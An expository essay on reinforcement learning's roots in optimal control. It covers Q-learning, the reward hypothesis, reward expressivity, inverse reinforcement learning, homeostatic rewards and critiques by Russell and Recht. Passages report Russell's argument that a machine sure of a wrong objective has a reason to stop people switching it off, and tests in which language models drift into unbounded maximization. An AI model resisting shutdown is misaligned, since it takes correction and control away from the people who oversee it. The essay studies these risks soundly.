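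Christopher Watkins, who worked at the Philips laboratories in England, read the pole-balancing paper on his way home from a 1987 workshop. In *Turing Award 2025*, a page congratulating Barto and Sutton on the prize, he recalls that the algorithm seemed unrelated to any other theory. He searched the company library for a framework that would explain it and found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Bellman and Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole decision process was known. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside the process and saw only one state at a time. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treats reinforcement learning as dynamic programming carried out step by step from experience, and introduces the Q-learning algorithm.

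### What Q-learning estimates

With a reward $r$ in place of a cost and a discount factor $\gamma$, Bellman's recursion for an endless run is

$$V(x) = \max_u \left[\, r + \gamma V(x') \,\right],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. If the next state is random, the bracket contains the average over the possibilities. Q-learning estimates this bracket. Watkins called it $Q(x,u)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $u$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state is the largest $Q$ available there, so $V$ drops out:

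$$Q(x,u) = r + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b).$$

The program keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action. After each step it corrects one of them:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \beta\left[\, r + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b) - Q(x,u) \,\right].$$

The program doesn't have the probabilities, so it uses the state that followed as a sample of the possible next states. The number $\beta$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target computed from that sample. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, call $\beta$ a gain, and the update resembles a proportional regulator, which reduces an error by a fraction at each step. But the target also moves, because it depends on other estimates.

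Suppose the simplified room is 1 degree too cold, and the heater can either add 1 degree or do nothing. The reward is $-(x^2+u^2)$, so heating earns −2 and brings the room to its setpoint, where the best total future reward is zero. Doing nothing earns −1 and leaves the room 1 degree too cold. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Every estimate starts at zero, and in each round the agent tries heating and then doing nothing.

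| Rounds | Estimate for heating | Estimate for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −1.43 |
| 5 | −1.94 | −2.26 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −2.78 |
| True value | −2 | −2.8 |

For the first four rounds, the program's estimate is higher for doing nothing than for heating, because doing nothing brings a higher immediate reward and the program hasn't yet learned that a cold room leads to more bad rewards. From the fifth round on, the estimate for heating is higher. The program has no equation for the heater and only observes what follows each action.

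In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the program stores them in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks the gain at a suitable rate. Dayan had written to Watkins to point out that the proof sketched in Watkins's thesis did not establish this. Continuing to try every action in every state is hard in practice, and Watkins now thinks that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm" and that controlling exploration is the other half.

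The method also recovers Kalman's regulator. For the simplified room without a discount, the cost version of $Q$ is

$$Q(x,u) = x^2+u^2+1.618(x+u)^2 = 2.618x^2 + 3.236xu + 2.618u^2.$$

A program that learns these three coefficients from experience can find the best action, $u = -0.618x$, by minimizing over $u$, without a model or a Riccati equation. Bradtke proved that a method of this kind converges to the optimal controller for a large class of LQR problems.

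Sutton and colleagues presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a branch of control theory. Engineers already had adaptive optimal controllers, but nearly all were indirect, meaning they estimated a model of the plant and recalculated the controls from it at each step. Q-learning is direct because it learns the control law without forming a model. This makes little difference for a linear regulator, where designing from a model takes little computation, but it can greatly reduce the computation needed at each step for a nonlinear plant.

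Direct learning doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality, because the table still needs an entry for every state and action. Sutton and colleagues suggested replacing the table with a neural network or another adjustable formula, but nobody then knew to what extent the convergence guarantees would still hold. In the early 1990s Gerry Tesauro combined a neural network with a related learning method to play backgammon, which has about $10^{20}$ states. His program eventually outplayed the world's best human players.

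### Reward, discount and setpoint

Reinforcement learning changed Bellman's and Kalman's problem in three ways. The smallest was to turn the cost into a reward. Changing the sign doesn't affect which actions are best, but the reward now reaches the learner as a signal. In Kalman's problem, the designer had to write the cost as a formula and solve for the gain, whereas a Q-learning program needs only a number after each action. That number can come from a sensor, a game's final score or a person pressing a button. A regulator's total cost can't fall below zero, but a reward can be positive at every step, so its total may have no upper limit.

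Discounting became standard because the total reward of a task that never ends can be infinite. A successful LQR has a finite total cost without a discount, because the cost falls to zero as the plant approaches its setpoint. But a robot that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns 2, so their totals can't be used to tell which is better. With a discount factor of 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20, and with 0.99 they are 100 and 200. The factor also affects which action is best. If a robot can have a reward of 1 now or 2 ten steps from now, it should take the immediate reward at 0.9, where the later one is worth 0.70, and wait at 0.99, where the later one is worth 1.81. Designers often choose the factor for mathematical convenience, but it is part of the goal, and if it is too low, even an optimal regulator can fail to stabilize its plant.

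The objective also no longer needed a setpoint. Sutton and colleagues divided control problems into tracking, where the output has to follow a reference, and optimization, where the objective need not involve one. They gave good reasons for wanting optimization. The designer of a walking robot may not be able to specify the path of each limb, but can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. A chemical plant's owner wants a high yield, not a particular temperature. They conceded that tracking had proved easier to analyse and produced more reliable controllers for many applications.

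A regulator is still a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward such as $-x^2$. But the field's usual examples include a robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion and another that earns 1 for every empty can it collects. Neither robot can reach a state in which the job is done, because more speed or another can always adds to the total, as distance from the setpoint did in the room with its cost reversed.

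### The reward hypothesis

Sutton turned this way of stating tasks into a general claim about goals. His reward hypothesis, posted online in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal (a single number at each step). In an interview published by AIhub, he called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal" and said that a general ability to maximize it is, almost by definition, intelligence. His interviewer replied that this sounded like the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who explained animal behaviour by rewards.

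In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further, arguing that perception, memory, planning and the other abilities associated with intelligence would all develop to help maximize one reward. Their example is a squirrel whose brain maximizes satiation, or "negative hunger". The example is odd because hunger has a natural end point, so the squirrel's reward is a regulator's cost with the sign reversed, at least until winter, when storing nuts becomes useful.

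Researchers also use the word "goal" in two senses, which *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes as maximizing total reward and accomplishing something such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. According to the reward hypothesis, a suitable reward can always capture the second sense. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what goals and purposes are.

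If a goal is just a particular way of behaving, the claim is true but nearly trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do, and −1 otherwise. This is the reward version of the cost $(u+Kx)^2$, and it is no more helpful for specifying a goal, because the designer must already know the policy.

### Goals that no reward expresses

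In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked the question with more demanding definitions of a task, which could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

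A small example shows how a reward can fail. A factory runs one of two pumps by day and one by night. To share the wear, the manager accepts pump 1 by day and pump 2 by night, or the reverse, but not the same pump on both shifts. The state is the current shift. A Markov reward assigns a number to each pump on each shift, so a schedule's total is a day part plus a night part. Let $W(i,j)$ be the total for pump $i$ by day and pump $j$ by night. Then

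$$W(1,2)+W(2,1) = W(1,1)+W(2,2),$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. If both mixed schedules had higher totals than the other two, the left side would be larger. So no reward ranks the schedules as the manager does.

One fix is to put the previous pump into the state and reward a change of pump, much as Bellman put the latest disturbance into the state when disturbances were correlated. Reward machines instead add a small memory to the reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a machine that alternates between two states to show that they can express a ranking that Markov rewards can't. Another fix is to use more than one reward. The manager could require each pump to run at least one shift a day, which sets a minimum on each of two totals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that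 several reward signals can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

Markov rewards cannot express some tasks because a policy that mixes optimal actions is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every state, so a policy that switches between them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

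Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), work out what Sutton's claim assumes about goals, without confirming or refuting it. They treat a goal as a preference between possible futures, including uncertain ones. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. These require that a person can compare any two futures, that the preferences contain no cycles, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't reverse the preference between them. A numerical utility $U$ can represent such preferences, but $U$ need not be a sum of rewards.

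Their remaining condition concerns time. Let $A$ and $B$ be two futures and let $t$ be a first step that could come before either. The condition says that adding the step shrinks the difference between the futures by a fixed factor:

$$U(t,A) - U(t,B) = \gamma\left[\,U(A) - U(B)\,\right].$$

Rearranging gives

$$U(t,A) - \gamma U(A) = U(t,B) - \gamma U(B).$$

The left side doesn't involve $B$ and the right side doesn't involve $A$, so both must equal a number that depends only on the step. Call it $r(t)$. Then

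$$U(t,A) = r(t) + \gamma U(A),$$

which is the recursion behind Bellman's value function. Bowling and colleagues let the factor $\gamma$ differ from one step to another. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar result: in general, each step needs a multiplier as well as a reward, and a plain sum of rewards suffices only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom.

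The axiom against infinitely bad outcomes is the easiest to doubt. In *Maximum Principles* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht imagines telling a robot to make him coffee without running over his dog. The cost is high while he has no coffee and higher if the dog dies. Suppose a minute's wait costs 1 and the dog's death costs 10,000. If a detour round the dog adds two minutes, and the direct route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing it, the direct route has the lower expected cost. An owner who would accept no risk to the dog to save time has a goal that no finite cost can express. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that owners accept such risks whenever they drive with a dog in the car, so they don't actually want the absolute rule.

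*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on which Abel also worked, lists the reward hypothesis as a dogma because it excludes goals whose outcomes can't be compared or measured on one scale. Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a talk in which Abel was still arguing the case and asked whether reinforcement learning had settled its paradigm too early. The theorems about this hypothesis address whether a suitable reward exists, but designers can fail to find one even when it does.

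### Wiener's warning and Russell's standard model

Norbert Wiener raised that problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the year Kalman presented his regulator in Moscow. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A regulator that held the stock at a setpoint would have slowed production as the warehouse filled.

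Wiener did not recommend setpoints, however. He worried that machines act faster than people can understand them. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs of the time could beat their programmers. He described human action as feedback, and compared a factory owner who gets information six months late to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand because he can't sense the position of his limbs. If people can't intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

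He expected the same trouble with learning machines that might one day control nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell built a general criticism of his field on this passage. He calls the prevailing approach, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it, the standard model. He finds the same model in control theory, where a controller minimizes a cost function, and in operations research, statistics and economics. Each field treats the objective as correct and given from outside. Russell argues that this becomes dangerous as machines become more capable, because a machine that is certain of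 a wrong objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Control engineers used the same model for decades without such results, although some of their optimal controllers failed in other ways. Their plants were small, and a regulator's cost could not fall further once the plant reached its setpoint. Designers also changed the weights whenever a simulation looked wrong, so the objective was never final. Russell's criticism applies most strongly when a machine acts in a wide domain and nobody can revise its objective in time.

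### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If people can't write down the right reward, a machine might infer it from what they do. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in 2000 and called the problem inverse reinforcement learning. They asked Kalman's inverse question about Markov decision processes, which is what rewards would make a given policy optimal.

Consider a homeowner who turns on the heat whenever her room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm. The heating brings the room from cold to warm in one step, and the room then stays warm. Let $d$ be how much better a step in a warm room is for her than a step in a cold one, and let $h$ be the price of heating. The warm room is worth $d + h$ more to her than the cold one, because in the cold room she will also have to pay for heating. Heating now costs $h$ and gains $\gamma(d+h)$ compared with waiting a step,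 so her behaviour is optimal if

$$d \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,h.$$

We can infer only this inequality from her behaviour. She may love warmth and barely notice the bill, or she may be almost indifferent to both. A reward of zero everywhere, with free heating, also fits, since every policy is then optimal. The inference also depends on the discount factor. Her preference for warmth must be at least a ninth of the price of heating at $\gamma = 0.9$, and at least equal to the price at $\gamma = 0.5$.

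Ng and Russell knew that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. To choose among the other rewards, they limited the size of the rewards, preferred simple ones, and looked for one under which the observed actions beat the next best ones by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but the choice comes from the method, not from the homeowner. Observing other people in other conditions can narrow the set of rewards, but only if we assume they share her goals.

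*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* also warns practitioners that the inferred reward may be inadequate unless the person's preferences obey the axioms. Recht goes further, considering inverse optimal control too ill-posed to explain natural systems. He thinks that usually "no single optimization problem describes any interesting system". If he is right, there may be no true reward for the method to find.

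Russell proposes keeping this ambiguity in the machine's design, so that it aims to satisfy human preferences but remains uncertain what they are. Suppose a heating controller finds the room cold and assigns a 60 per cent probability to the owner wanting heat, which would be worth 1 to her. Otherwise she is saving fuel, and heating would be worth −2. Heating without asking has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. If the annoyance of being asked is worth −0.1 to her, asking first has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. A controller that was certain she wanted heat would have no reason to ask. The advantage of asking depends on the owner being available and answering truthfully, and on the controller's model including the right possibilities.

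### Rewards with a setpoint

A different response is to keep reward but build the setpoint back into it. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed this in 2014 as a theory of animal motivation, called homeostatic reinforcement learning. An animal has internal quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a setpoint. Its drive $D$ measures how far these quantities are from their setpoints, and the reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive:

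$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Suppose an animal's energy level is 6, its setpoint is 10, a meal adds 3 and the drive is the distance from the setpoint. The first meal reduces the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. The second takes the animal to 12 and raises the drive to 2, for a reward of −1. If every meal earned the same reward, as every can does for the robot, the animal should eat forever.

Adding up the rewards with a discount factor gives

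$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the animal that collects the most reward is the one that keeps the discounted sum of its later drives lowest. This let Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and maintaining physiological stability are the same objective. They needed a discount because without one the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, so an animal that ends at its setpoint earns the same total however long it went hungry on the way. With a discount, it earns more by returning promptly. In ordinary LQR problems a discount weakens the incentive to regulate, but here it supplies that incentive because the reward measures progress toward the setpoint instead of distance from it.

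The theory also covers animals that act before a disturbance arrives. Rats that have learned to expect an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, warm themselves up beforehand. Kalman's regulator also acts early when it knows a future disturbance, which a simple thermostat can't do. Keramati and Gutkin fitted the theory to experiments that other researchers had already done, so its success shows that reward learning can produce regulation, but not how animals' brains do it.

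Homeostatic reward is consistent with the reward hypothesis because it is still a reward. It only excludes open-ended rewards. When an agent regulates several quantities, its designer can also make the drive grow faster than the distance from the set points. If the drive is the sum of the squared distances, being 4 units short of water and 0 short of food gives a drive of 16, while being 2 units short of each gives 8. An agent with this drive can't make up for severe thirst by eating.

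In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested whether language models would hold a target that a prompt described in words. In some tests a model had to keep a quantity near a target value through a long series of decisions, and in others it had to balance several objectives. The models often started well, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In other runs they began to increase the quantity without limit, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest, and they usually did not recover.

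Pihlakas and co-authors concluded that the models have an underlying tendency to maximize a single objective, even though they seem to understand balanced ones. The evidence is stronger for the failures than for this explanation. In a long run, a language model's input includes its own earlier choices, so it may just be extending a pattern it has started. The models had not been trained on a homeostatic reward, so the tests don't show whether such training would work.

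### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The LQR reactor's controller stores a gain, not the cost that produced it. A similar question is whether an agent trained with a reward pursues that reward. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would qualify if it chose to receive the reward signal without eating. Turner strongly disagrees with the many people who expect very capable agents to be reward optimizers. In his view, reward changes an agent during training, and what the agent then pursues is a separate question.

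The argument is strongest for policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely when more reward than usual has followed it. The resulting policy need not represent reward anywhere. A 2023 note in the Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods. A Q-learning program, by contrast, stores estimates of future reward and picks the action with the highest one. But those estimates come from the states it visited in training. If someone switched off the reward after training and stopped the updates, the program would go on choosing the same actions.

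Policy gradient methods are also common in training language models, and they don't always maximize the quantity their users have in mind. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) studied training in which a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so the expected reward is the probability $p$ of a correct answer to a prompt. They showed that several popular algorithms in effect perform gradient ascent on a transformed version of $p$. This is $\log p$ for algorithms that train only on the correct answers, and the arcsine of $\sqrt p$ for GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt.

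The arcsine appears because GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. When scores are 0 or 1, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that score 1. Dividing by it is the same, up to a constant factor, as following the slope of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which shows how much a small improvement on a prompt counts.

| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward | Logarithm | Arcsine of the square root |
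|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.11 | 1.67 |

For a single prompt, all three are highest when the model answers correctly every time. But a model that can't always answer every prompt correctly has to trade improvement on some prompts for improvement on others. The logarithm gives an improvement on a hard prompt nine times the weight of an equal improvement on an easy one, while GRPO weights the two equally and gives less weight to prompts in the middle. So two laboratories with the same reward signal can train for different objectives, as two engineers did when they gave the reactor's error different weights.

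### Recht's critique

Recht traces the approach to Cold War planning, in which aerospace engineers developed optimal control to plot rocket trajectories. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he calls optimal control the foundation of reinforcement learning, but argues that it can't support the claims people build on it, the most ambitious being that the right cost function and proper Bayesian updating give a universal way to make decisions. Problems with even moderately long horizons can't be solved exactly, and approximate dynamic programming leaves the designer unsure whether the machine is solving the original problem.

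Optimization is even harder when uncertain measurements keep the controller from reading the state. The problem is then at best PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists expect to mean that it has no efficient general method, and at worst undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Recht concludes that a supposedly superintelligent optimizer "isn't actually solving optimization problems". The LQR is an exception because it remains solvable with noisy sensors, but Doyle showed that it then loses its guaranteed margins.

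Recht's more modest complaint concerns design. In PID control, the designer tunes a few numbers in a controller whose form is fixed. Optimal control instead fixes the form of the problem, so the designer looks for a solvable problem close enough to the real one, a practice reinforcement learning researchers call reward shaping. Recht still finds this useful when someone would otherwise have to tune dozens of gains with no clear relation between them. But literally just minimizing cost gives "cheap, fragile garbage", and robustness comes from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

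Intractability results concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a machine can act well without an exact solution. Tesauro's backgammon program, for example, played well without solving the game. Recht's argument is therefore about how to describe the machine, not whether reward is useful. If a program only approximates the maximum, its behavior depends as much on its approximation errors as on its goal, so its reward function alone doesn't predict what it will do.

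One way to measure those errors is to return to Kalman's problem. Recht (2018), in *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a linearization principle, which holds that a learning method that does crazy things on linear models will also do crazy things on complex nonlinear ones. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) recommends the LQR with an unknown plant as a benchmark, because the Riccati equation gives the lowest possible cost to anyone who knows the plant. The test includes a plant that is unstable without control. At the time, researchers were comparing learning methods on more elaborate tasks whose highest achievable reward was unknown, so they could not tell how close a trained agent had come to it.
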